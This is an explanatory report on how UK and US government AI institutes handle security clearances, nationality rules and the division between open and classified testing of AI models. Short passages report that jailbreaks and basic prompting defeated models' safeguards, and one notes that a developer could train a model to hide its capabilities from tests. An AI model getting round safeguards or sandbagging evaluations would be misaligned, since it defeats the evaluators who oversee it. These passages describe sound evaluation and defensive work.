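# Security clearances and national-security work in the UK and US government AI institutes

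## How clearances and nationality rules work in the UK and the US

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a small government institute that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its *Careers* page dates the launch to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. Both institutes recruit machine-learning researchers,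 who move freely between countries, and work with intelligence and defence agencies, which share secrets only with people a government has vetted.

Four decisions determine whether a researcher can do a particular piece of work at either institute, and outsiders often confuse them. Employment law governs whether the institute may employ the person, and nationality matters most here. Security clearance, which the British call vetting, is a government's decision that it may trust a named person with information or sites up to a stated level of sensitivity. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person sees only the secret material that the job requires. Classification applies to the work, whoever does it. A test of an AI model is classified if the law makes its methods, data or results secret.

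In the US, a person can be eligible for access to classified information without having it. The defence department counts eligible people with access separately from those without it, as a chart in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows. The report is from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the US government. In the UK, a post that requires a clearance can include work that is not secret. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advert of summer 2026 made a clearance a condition of appointment, but the duties included contributing to open-source software.

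### The British clearance levels

The British government classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, as Security Cleared Jobs' *National security vetting UK* explains. The checks on people generally become stricter at higher classifications. The residence periods in the table come from recruitment pages, and the rest comes from the government's guidance *National security vetting*, last updated in September 2024.

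| Check | What it adds to the one above | What it permits | UK residence expected | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | OFFICIAL material; SECRET only exceptionally and under supervision | No stated period | None stated |
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Security questionnaire, employer's records, spent convictions, Security Service (MI5) records | Work near people, sites or material that terrorists might target | Usually 3 years | After 10 years |
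| Security Check (SC) | Credit and financial history | Regular access to SECRET; occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET | Normally the past 5 years | After 10 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Full review of finances, long interview, interviews with referees | Regular access to TOP SECRET; any access to TOP SECRET codeword material | In one advert, 5 of the past 10 years | After 7 years |

BPSS is a pre-employment check, not a clearance, and employers run it on every civil servant. CTC is a clearance that guards against terrorism, but it does not give access to SECRET files. A researcher who needs regular access to SECRET material needs SC. DV involves a much closer look at the person and is required for handling TOP SECRET codeword material, which has extra controls. Enhanced SC and Enhanced DV cover small numbers of specific posts. Some contractors face shorter review periods than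 those in the table, and the body that carries the risk can bring any review forward.

The official guidance on clearance levels gives no residence periods. *Are you eligible to apply?*, a Home Office recruitment page run by Manpower, gives three years as usual for CTC, and the AI Security Institute's engineering advert gives five for SC. Evidence for DV is thinner. One department's advert for a single post, handled by the recruiter Green Park, asked for at least five years' residence within the last ten. These periods exist because vetting staff have to find records, and a short stay in Britain leaves few of them. The Welsh parliament's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020) asks candidates about three years' residence but adds that a shortfall is not necessarily a bar, provided the checks produce enough information to support a decision. Words such as "normally"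 and "usually" also leave departments some discretion.

Individuals cannot apply for a British security clearance themselves. A sponsor, usually the employer, must first confirm that the role needs one, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the guidance from the Cabinet Office unit of the same name, which does most of the vetting. The sponsor, not the individual, then owns the clearance. The unit advises candidates not to leave their current job until the sponsor confirms the clearance and a start date. A researcher at an AI company therefore cannot complete the vetting in advance and has to wait for it after accepting a government offer.

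### Who may join the British Civil Service

Nationality is a separate requirement. The Cabinet Office's *Annex A*, which sets out the Civil Service nationality rules, starts from a general statutory ban on employing "aliens", meaning anyone who is not a British, Irish or Commonwealth citizen or a British protected person. The ban exempts "relevant Europeans", who are mainly European nationals with rights under the post-Brexit settlement scheme but also include certain Turkish workers and some family members.

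These rules have rather odd results for AI recruitment. An Indian, Canadian or Australian researcher is not classed as an alien and may take any ordinary Civil Service post if they have the right to work in Britain. An American from a Californian AI company is classed as an alien, and a French researcher who first moved to London in 2024, too late for the settlement scheme, usually is too.

A department can still hire such a person under an aliens' certificate. For a named individual, the department must show either that no suitably qualified UK national is available or that the candidate has exceptional qualifications or experience, and the Minister for the Civil Service must consent. Each certificate lasts five years, after which the department may issue another if the conditions still hold. The Cabinet Office gives Parliament a yearly list of the certificates in force. A person who later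 becomes a British citizen can move to a permanent appointment. The AI Security Institute seems to intend to use the flexibility it has, since its 2026 *Expression of Interest* form encourages applicants who do not meet the standard nationality requirements.

How often it does so is harder to establish. Baroness Lloyd (2026), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, told the House of Lords that the department employed 18 civil servants on Skilled Worker visas in February 2026. That figure covers all of DSIT, not just the institute, and may include people who need no certificate, such as Canadians.

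The law keeps reserved posts for UK nationals, and no certificate can make an exception. Every job in the Security Service, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, is automatically reserved. Elsewhere, a minister may reserve a post if it falls into certain categories and the minister judges that it requires special allegiance to the Crown. These categories include posts with access to intelligence from those three agencies, or to other information whose misuse might damage national security. DSIT could therefore lawfully reserve a job at the AI Security Institute that handled GCHQ reporting and leave another job there open to any nationality. About 75% of Civil Service posts are open to Commonwealth and European nationals, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment* page.

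Dual nationals qualify through either nationality, so a person with British and Turkish passports may in principle apply for any post. But departments can add conditions to reserved posts, including some about where applicants have lived or their parents' nationality. The DV post that Green Park advertised was open only to sole UK nationals.

### The American clearance levels

US clearances are named after the classification of the information they give access to. Information is Secret if its release could be expected to cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be expected to be exceptionally grave. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a further set of controls on intelligence sources and methods, not a higher level. The responsible agency approves each person for each compartment separately, which in effect limits access to people who need to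 know. The *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026), an industry guide, reports about 1.26 million Top Secret holders, of whom roughly 900,000 have SCI access.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes 85% of federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025) fact sheet. Official statistics list Secret cases under "moderate risk" and Top Secret cases under "high risk". Britain reviews a clearance after seven or ten years, while the US government now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated record checks flag events such as new debts and arrests as they occur. DCSA retired periodic reinvestigations almost entirely at the end of June 2026.

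### Citizenship in American federal employment

US law is much stricter than British law about who may join the ordinary civil service. The present rule dates from 1976. In June of that year the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976) decision struck down a Civil Service Commission regulation that excluded non-citizens, though the justices accepted that overriding national interests might justify such a requirement. Three months later President Gerald Ford decided that the national interest did require it. Ford (1976), in *Executive Order 11935*, limited both the competitive examination and appointment to the competitive service to citizens and nationals of the United States. (Nationals here are mainly people from American Samoa.)

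The order lets an agency hire a non-citizen for a competitive post only when no qualified citizen is available, according to the government's archived guidance *Employment of Noncitizens*. That is hard to show for a research job in Washington. Exceptional talent alone is not enough, though it can be in Britain.

Immigration law must also permit the person to work, and the annual appropriations act bars agencies from paying many non-citizens. The federal jobs site USAJOBS lists both limits beside Ford's 1976 order. Congress renews the pay ban each year and has changed its wording; recent versions let agencies pay a lawful permanent resident who is seeking citizenship. According to *Federal Employment of Non-Citizens Detailed Policy Information with Citations*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, these two limits also apply to the excepted service,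 the posts that agencies fill outside the normal competition, but Ford's order does not. A green-card holder seeking citizenship could therefore take an excepted post at NIST if one were available.

Under Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, only US citizens are eligible for access to classified information. A non-citizen with special expertise can at most receive limited access for a specific project, when an agency has compelling reasons. The access cannot go beyond what the United States would release to the person's own country, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. Contractors' staff receive this access through a Limited Access Authorization, which goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence information, so it would be of little use to someone testing AI models alongside an intelligence agency.

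The two countries differ most on nationality. The UK government can employ a foreign researcher, clear them to SC and give them access to SECRET files, unless the post is reserved for UK nationals. The US government ties both ordinary civil-service jobs and clearances to citizenship.

### How long clearance takes

The UK government no longer publishes detailed figures on how long vetting takes. The most recent are in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). Personnel Today reported that the vetting unit aimed at the time to complete 85% of Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) and Security Check (SC) cases within 25 days, and 85% of Developed Vetting (DV) cases within 95 days. It completed 15% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days in September 2022, and 36% by November. The share of DV cases completed within 95 days rose from 7% in April to 54%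 in November. DV renewals were taking 255 days on average.

Dan Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, told Parliament that the vetting unit's recovery programme had finished in April 2024 and that the unit was meeting all its targets. But when an MP asked what share of CTC and SC cases had taken less than 25 days, Jarvis (2025), in *Government Departments*, gave no number, and in April 2026 Jarvis, in *Defence*, said that detailed figures could prejudice national security. He also said that the unit regularly reviews its targets with departments, so the targets it is meeting may not be the old ones of 25 and 95 days. In the exchange in Hansard's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025), an MP told the Commons that constituents in Barrow, where the country builds its nuclear submarines, had lost job offers because of vetting delays, which is a reason for some caution about the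 claim that the unit has recovered.

The American figures are more recent and more plentiful, but inconsistent. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives an average of 85 days for moderate-risk cases and 148 for high-risk ones in January to March 2026, against targets of 40 and 75. These times are measured from when an agency starts collecting the applicant's information to when the decision reaches a government database. The averages cover only the fastest 90% of cases, a method Congress set in 2004. The council has begun to count every case. In the next quarter, the investigation stage alone averaged 67 days for high-risk cases under the old method and 82 under the new one.

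Contractors wait longer than the government-wide average. In September 2026 the trade site ClearanceJobs reported that they waited 197 days for an initial Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret. Of those 243 days, the investigation took 97 and the decision 126. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that the government-wide figure includes a very large number of military recruits, which explains part of the gap. None of these figures is specific to NIST, but a computer scientist with a complicated foreign history probably resembles the contractor population more than a new soldier. GAO, Congress's audit office, found significant reliability problems in the underlying records (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025).

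People going through US vetting can often start work before the full investigation ends, on a preliminary decision based on partial checks. According to the council, about 80% can do so, although only about half of agencies supplied data. Preliminary decisions took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk cases and 24 days for high-risk ones in April to June 2026. People who already hold a clearance move even faster. Transfers within the defence department took about two days, which gives an institute that needs staff quickly a reason to borrow them from defence rather than hire from a university.

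### What delays or blocks a clearance

Time abroad mostly delays a clearance, because British and American investigators have trouble confirming where someone lived and worked in another country. In Britain, an application can also fail if there are too few records of that time. Foreign relatives raise the concern that another government might pressure the applicant through them. British vetting staff look especially at ties to countries with which the UK has "more challenging relationships", in the words of the Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)* page. Close family in China or Russia will presumably attract more questions than close family in Canada.

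The British vetting interview usually lasts about three hours and covers past drug use, money, travel, family and general political views. The assessor weighs how serious any conduct was, how often it happened and whether it leaves the person open to blackmail. UK Security Vetting says that embarrassing facts seldom stop a clearance, but that lying about them or withholding them can. American adjudicators work from thirteen published guidelines, including ones on foreign influence, foreign preference, drugs and finances. Dual citizenship and past drug use do not by themselves disqualify an American. Adjudicators consider how recent and how frequent the drug use was, but a federal statute forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses drugs unlawfully.

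A refusal of clearance in Britain can be hard to contest. The authority may withhold its reasons on security grounds, and job applicants without an offer have no right of appeal. Employees and contractors can appeal within the organisation and then to an independent panel.

### Three candidates

Three hypothetical researchers apply in January 2027. Helen is a citizen who has just returned from four years at a university in Zurich. Rafael is Brazilian and has lived for eight years in the country where he is applying. Luc is a citizen who also has French nationality, has never lived abroad, and has parents in Lyon. Helen and Luc are British in the UK example and American in the US example, where Rafael is a permanent resident seeking citizenship. The dates below assume the old UK targets and the latest US averages.

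| Candidate | UK post needing BPSS only | UK post needing SC | UK reserved post needing DV | US competitive post, unclassified | US Top Secret post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | Early 2027 | January 2032 under the normal rule; sooner at the department's discretion | Possibly mid-2027, depending on the residence rule | Early 2027 | June 2027 or later |
| Rafael | Once he has an aliens' certificate | About a month after the certificate | Only after he becomes British | Only if no qualified citizen is available | Only after he becomes American |
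| Luc | Early 2027 | February 2027 | Spring 2027, unless limited to sole UK nationals | Early 2027 | June 2027 |

Helen's British passport satisfies every nationality rule but doesn't count towards the residence requirements. She can begin ordinary research as soon as BPSS is complete, although the institute's strong preference for people eligible for CTC may count against her until 2030. For SC, applicants normally need to have lived in the UK for the past five years, which she will not have done until January 2032. The DV advert's wording suits her better, because she spent six of the last ten years in Britain. Vetting staff would still have to look into her time in Zurich, and a department might well refuse to let her use the looser residence wording as a shortcut. In the United States, no general rule makes a returning citizen wait a fixed number of years, but her file is likely to be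 among the slowest 10%, which the headline average excludes.

Rafael has the opposite problem. His eight years in Britain meet the normal residence requirement for SC, but because he is Brazilian, he needs DSIT to certify him as exceptional. If it does, he could be reading SECRET material years before Helen. An Indian citizen would not need the certificate. Rafael cannot hold a reserved post, whatever his talent or record. In the United States, he could take an excepted post, if the centre had one, and work on open evaluations of AI models. He could in theory get limited access, but it would not allow him to do Top Secret work.

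Luc can take almost any post in either country. Investigators will ask him extra questions because his parents live in Lyon, but these should not delay him long, since France is a close ally of both governments. If his parents lived in Tehran and he held an Iranian passport, his formal legal position would be the same, but the investigation would probably take much longer. In the United States, SCI access would need a further decision by the agency that controls the intelligence. In Britain, his only firm obstacle would be a department that chose to exclude all dual nationals, as the advertiser of that DV post did.

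## 2023 to 2024: the UK recruits outside researchers to work on security risks

The British institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million and almost no researchers. In June the government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, its chair, and he asked AI specialists "across the world" to get in touch. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, shared his appeal and its online form with a community long interested in catastrophic risks from AI. The appeal set no conditions on nationality or clearance.

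### From one researcher to more than thirty

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. In September 2023 the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce and published its first progress report, which measured growth by adding up the researchers' years of experience. This measure is rather flattering, because one senior recruit can add as many years as several junior ones. Headcount figures are less complete. An undated ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary questions, gives a figure of 14 researchers. The answer uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, which dates it to between September and early November 2023.

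| Date | Researchers | Combined years of experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | None announced |
| September 2023 | Not stated | Over 50 | 6 |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Late October 2023 | Not stated | 150 | 11 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 | Over 20 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not stated | Not stated |

The first recruits had worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and research groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and David Krueger came from Cambridge to help plan the research. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October. The third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), announced two more research directors: Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist. By then Krueger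 was returning to academia after six months. None of the researchers named in the progress reports came from an intelligence or defence agency, although such agencies seldom publicise their staff.

Hiring was the hardest part of the Frontier AI Taskforce's work, according to its second progress report (2023). Companies paid far more and offered more prestige, so the taskforce used its mission to attract candidates. It also offered well above normal Civil Service pay. In the summer of 2024, the AI Safety Institute advertised for a senior research scientist with a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of up to £80,290.

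The researchers were a small minority among officials. Bhatti told MPs that the department's AI policy directorate and the institute together had roughly 200 officials (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024, and had a little over half that many in May. Research Professional News reported that month that the House of Commons science committee had praised the "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to let the institute keep recruiting the staff it needed.

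### Security officials and the case for working inside government

Three of the first seven members of the taskforce's advisory board held senior national-security posts. Anne Keast-Butler was the director of GCHQ. Matt Collins was Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security, and Alex van Someren was Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. The other four were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the investor Matt Clifford and a senior doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard. The taskforce explained that some of the risks it studied touched on national security. The board gave the agencies a channel to the researchers from the first months, but its membership is not evidence that the researchers saw secret intelligence.

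The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, keeping Hogarth, the research team and the advisory board. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argues for putting the work inside government because developers' own safety research had no common standard, outsiders could not verify most of the companies' results, and officials needed to understand the technology before they could regulate it. It also argues that only governments can run evaluations on national-security issues, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Donelan (2023), the technology secretary, added in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that such tests could have legal consequences for private actors. She gave no example, but a company testing how far a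 model could help with a chemical weapon would presumably face such consequences.

Private firms carried out much of the early work, so the claim that only governments can do this is too strong for that period. The taskforce's cyber partner was Trail of Bits, a security consultancy. Its experts broke a cyberattack into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or extracting data, and scored language models on each one against expert performance. They concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The scores were based on the experts' judgement, and there was no comparison group of novices working without a model.

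Another contractor, Faculty, tested the safeguards that developers build into models. Basic prompting got past one model's safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. The institute's partners on biology included RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Its own staff put 101 microbiology questions to models released between 2021 and 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% across those releases. The AI Safety Institute (2024) published these findings in its account of its approach to evaluations. None of them obviously depended on secret knowledge, so the argument about sensitive knowledge applied mainly to tests that the institute had yet to build. The founding paper committed the institute to drawing on the expertise of the defence and national-security community for those tests.

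### What the early adverts required

Most of the early technical posts had light security requirements. Several of the adverts are available only as copies on commercial job sites, which sometimes leave out the date or the standard Civil Service terms.

| Post | Date | Nationality | Security check stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior research engineer | Undated, early | None stated | None stated |
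| Researcher or engineer, specialised biology and chemistry models | May 2024 | Ordinary Civil Service rules | BPSS |
| Senior software engineer | June 2024 | Ordinary rules, with secondment as an alternative | BPSS |
| Senior research scientist | Summer 2024 | Ordinary rules, with secondment as an alternative | BPSS |
| Research scientist, human studies in biology and chemistry | Undated | UK nationals only | BPSS |
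| Technical lead, biological and chemical models | Undated, about a year after the launch | UK nationals only | DV |

The last post in the table was the most restricted. The AI Safety Institute's *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models* described it as a reserved position and made continued employment conditional on getting and keeping DV, the clearance for regular access to TOP SECRET material. But in the general terms at the foot of the advert, the institute required only BPSS, the basic pre-employment check, and strongly preferred people eligible for CTC, the counter-terrorism clearance. It said any higher requirement would be an exception, stated in the relevant advert.

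Yet a post with no such restrictions covered similar subject matter. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* advert of May 2024 was also for work on specialised biology and chemistry models, in a team that studied scenarios such as the design of biological agents. The technical lead, however, would manage a research programme and build relationships with the national-security community, and may have needed DV more for talking to that community than for the experiments. Another possibility is that the institute tightened its rules for the whole team during 2024. The surviving dates fit that explanation but are too few to establish it.

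The AI Safety Institute wanted someone in its human-studies post to run trials of how much AI tools help experts and non-experts with scientific work, including laboratory tasks. It accepted only UK nationals but named no security check above BPSS. A finding that a model greatly helps novices with dangerous laboratory work would plausibly be sensitive enough to justify reserving the post for UK nationals, even if nobody on the project handled SECRET material.

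Both restricted posts also involved sharing results. The institute expected the technical lead to share findings with the "wider community" as well as government, and listed a record of peer-reviewed publications as desirable for the human-studies scientist.

### How contractors and secondees widened the pool

Nationality rules apply to people the Civil Service employs, so the institute could bring in other researchers if another organisation employed them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) advert encouraged people who did not meet the rules to apply anyway, because the institute might be able to second them from "either your current employer or a third party organisation". The second option would apparently allow an American whose employer in California refused to lend her to join another organisation and come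 to the institute from there.

However, the department would not sponsor visas through that campaign, so foreign applicants needed some other right to work in Britain. The two posts reserved for UK nationals did not offer foreigners secondment as an alternative. Anyone on secondment still needed clearance to see secret material.

The arrangement nevertheless reversed the usual pattern of government hiring, with fewer nationality restrictions for many technical roles than for non-technical ones. On its careers page from around February 2025, when it took its present name, the AI Security Institute told applicants that it could work with nearly all nationalities in many technical roles, while non-technical staff had to meet the Civil Service nationality rules.

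In October 2023 the taskforce also signed contracts with Faculty, Gryphon Scientific and Advai, according to the North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). The chemistry and biology team used outside contractors to write test questions, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Research Engineer* (2024) advert. The team's own members included a biosecurity expert and a former venture capitalist with a doctorate in biotechnology. The co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment to design tests of AI's effects on society.

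Short stays suited people who did not want to leave a university or company for good. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Senior Research Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* advert, one of the earliest, asked for at least four days a week for six months, and later adverts asked for a year. High clearances were hard to fit into such short stays, because even under the vetting unit's old target of 95 days for a DV case, vetting could take up half of a six-month stay.

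The government wanted tests free of commercial pressure, but it also planned to take staff on secondment from the AI companies whose models it would test. To address this, the taskforce said every appointment would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy, and the usual restrictions on later jobs would apply when people left.

### The 2024 agreement with the United States

On 1 April 2024 Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between their two institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises what the partners intended to do:

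- develop a shared approach to evaluations and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- collaborate on technical safety research;
- "explore" exchanges of staff;
- share information across all their activities, subject to national laws, regulations and contracts.

These commitments were cautious. A publicly available model was the easiest place to begin because it raises few secrecy problems for the companies or the two governments. The institutes agreed only to explore staff exchanges, and US law would have made a full exchange awkward because it largely limits ordinary federal posts and clearances to citizens. The most important condition made sharing subject to national law, which covers classified information, and to contracts, which presumably include the institutes' agreements with AI companies. The summary contains no procedure for sharing classified results or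 recognising each other's clearances.

Two weeks later, Donelan told MPs that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). By October the British side had "begun to operationalise" joint testing, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

The AI Safety Institute also looked for people abroad in other ways. In its *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit on both sides of the Atlantic, and a partnership with Canada that would allow secondments between the two countries' institutes.

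### Open tools and confidential tests

Officials believed that the institute could publish much of its science and still work on national security. In the founding paper they promised to make its work "available to the world", though they also wrote about sharing findings "appropriately". Sunak's government had set an example shortly before the summit, when it published a discussion paper on AI risk that included previously classified information. Hogarth called the decision unusual and described it as a way to ground the debate in evidence.

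The institute shared its testing software but kept much of the content of its tests confidential. In May 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running tests on AI models, for anyone to use. Hogarth argued that open-source software could help companies, universities and governments coordinate. In February, the institute had said that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to do well on them or to hide its capabilities. The institute also said it would publish only a selection of results and restrict proprietary, sensitive and national-security information.

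Viscount Camrose (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the House of Lords that the institute would publish its findings and make them available to Parliament where appropriate, subject to the same three restrictions.

The institute's first published results reflect the compromise. It tested five models on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of their safeguards and their ability to act autonomously, but identified them only by colours, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Readers learned that even basic methods could defeat the safeguards, without learning which companies' models were affected. Commercial confidentiality is probably enough to explain the colours, but readers outside government cannot tell whether the institute has left something out to protect a company, a test or a state secret.

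Officials were open about these limits on publication and about how hard it was to compete with company salaries, but they said much less about vetting. None of the four progress reports covers how long clearances took, or whether researchers without them could do the most sensitive work. Hogarth came closest in May 2024, when he mentioned the "difficulties and bureaucracy" that the team had overcome but didn't describe them.

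## 2024: the US separates open testing from classified testing

The American institute also dates from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that the United States would create one inside NIST. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards, and most of its work is public. The Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute would build on NIST's long history of standards work and bring together companies, civil society and government agencies. In May 2024 NIST added the scientific argument that researchers had no standard metrics for advanced AI and only underdeveloped methods for testing it.

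Congress had also partly separated NIST's security standards from secret work. NIST explained in 2014 that a 2002 law made it responsible for security standards for federal information systems other than national-security systems. The law also required NIST to consult agencies such as the NSA. A civilian agency like NIST can give researchers plenty of work that doesn't require a clearance, although its ordinary posts are still limited to US citizens.

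The institute's first director was Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy aide at the White House, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, became chief technology officer. Five more leaders followed in April 2024: Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had sat on the British taskforce's advisory board; Adam Russell, the chief vision officer; Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist; Mark Latonero, a White House technology official; and Mara Campbell, a Commerce Department manager. Of the five, only Russell had worked for defence and intelligence research agencies, according to the biographies in the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

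National security was part of the technical work from the start. Christiano's job was to test models for "capabilities of national security concern". In *U.S. AI Safety Institute*, a presentation to NIST's advisory committee in June 2024, Kelly also named such capabilities as the initial focus of testing. The institute's staff was largely new. In March 2025 virtually all its employees were still on probation, which mainly applies to recent hires, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). Some may have had clearances from earlier jobs, but there seems to be no public count.

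### Who tested what under the October 2024 memorandum

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 24 October 2024, divided the testing between civilian and security agencies. Companies' participation was voluntary. A June 2026 executive order changed this division.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
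|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The institute | NSA's AI Security Center, to be ready within 120 days |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The institute | No lead agency yet; a joint roadmap due within 210 days and an Energy Department pilot within 270 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Department of Energy, to be ready within 120 days |
| Models acting autonomously | The institute | None assigned |

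Cyberattack testing was split between the institute, which could measure a model's hacking skills with unclassified exercises, and the NSA, which was to build rapid classified tests of how far a misused model could speed up offensive operations. Nuclear work went entirely to the Department of Energy, mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). These tests could use restricted data, the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons. So much of the relevant knowledge is secret by law that a separate open programme at NIST would presumably have achieved little.

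The arrangements for biological and chemical tests were less settled. The institute was to write the roadmap for classified tests with the Energy and Homeland Security departments, in consultation with the Pentagon. They also had to make sure nobody mistook the tests for an attempt to develop weapons.

The institute was also the government's main point of contact for AI developers. Other agencies had to send it their test results within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer. Its staff might therefore have had to warn a developer without being able to examine the evidence.

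Trump succeeded Biden a month before the earliest of these deadlines, which was 21 February 2025 for the NSA and the Department of Energy. A classified annex covered further issues, including hostile states' use of AI, so the published text may not describe the whole division of work.

### One model's path: Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded version on 22 October, two days before Biden's memorandum. How the model was tested shows that open and classified testing were already separate in practice and that the memorandum largely formalised this.

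The US and UK institutes tested the upgraded version before release and published their results in November, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards:

- **Cyberattacks.** The model solved 32.5% of the US institute's 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the British tests, most of them private, it solved 36% of the tasks at "apprentice" level, against 29%.
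- **Software development.** The Americans asked the model to improve other machine-learning models. It achieved 57% of the improvement that human experts had managed, against 48% for the best comparison model.
- **Safeguards.** Publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, worked in most cases.
- **Biology.** The model usually scored well below human experts on research questions. With access to bioinformatics software it did better, and sometimes beat them.

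An uncleared researcher at the US institute could in principle have worked on all of this, but unclassified work was not always public. The British institute withheld its biology findings, so an American outside the two institutes could not read them, even though no clearance was required.

The NNSA ran the nuclear tests separately. Its specialists began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that ran until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Axios describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the June version, so the NNSA and the two institutes may have tested different versions.

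The uncleared researcher could not have entered the test environment, read the specialists' questions or seen which of the model's answers worried them. A Top Secret clearance would not have been enough by itself, because the need-to-know rule still applied and the nuclear work belonged to another department. She could have done more in cyber testing, where she could have written hacking challenges and scored the model on them, but she could not have compared the results with the NSA's knowledge of real operations. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic seems to have published anything about a classified cyber test of this model.

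Anthropic, which built the model, also learned little. In its safety report on a later model, Claude Opus 4, it said that it ran no nuclear-risk tests of its own and that the NNSA shared "only high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic did not publish the results.

After a year of testing, the NNSA did share some useful information with Anthropic. It gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons rather than, say, nuclear medicine, written at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. The NNSA supplied example prompts, Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It did less well on real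 conversations, wrongly flagging some about news from the Middle East.

People without clearances could therefore build a safeguard from classified work, but they had to trust the list. If the NNSA had left out a warning sign because it was classified, the company's engineers could not have known.

In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint report on their open tests of a second model, OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, but again not nuclear risk.

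### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce to coordinate this divided work. Its full name was Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The institute chaired it, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- the Defense Department, with the NSA and the Pentagon's main AI office;
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
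- the Homeland Security Department, with its cybersecurity agency, CISA;
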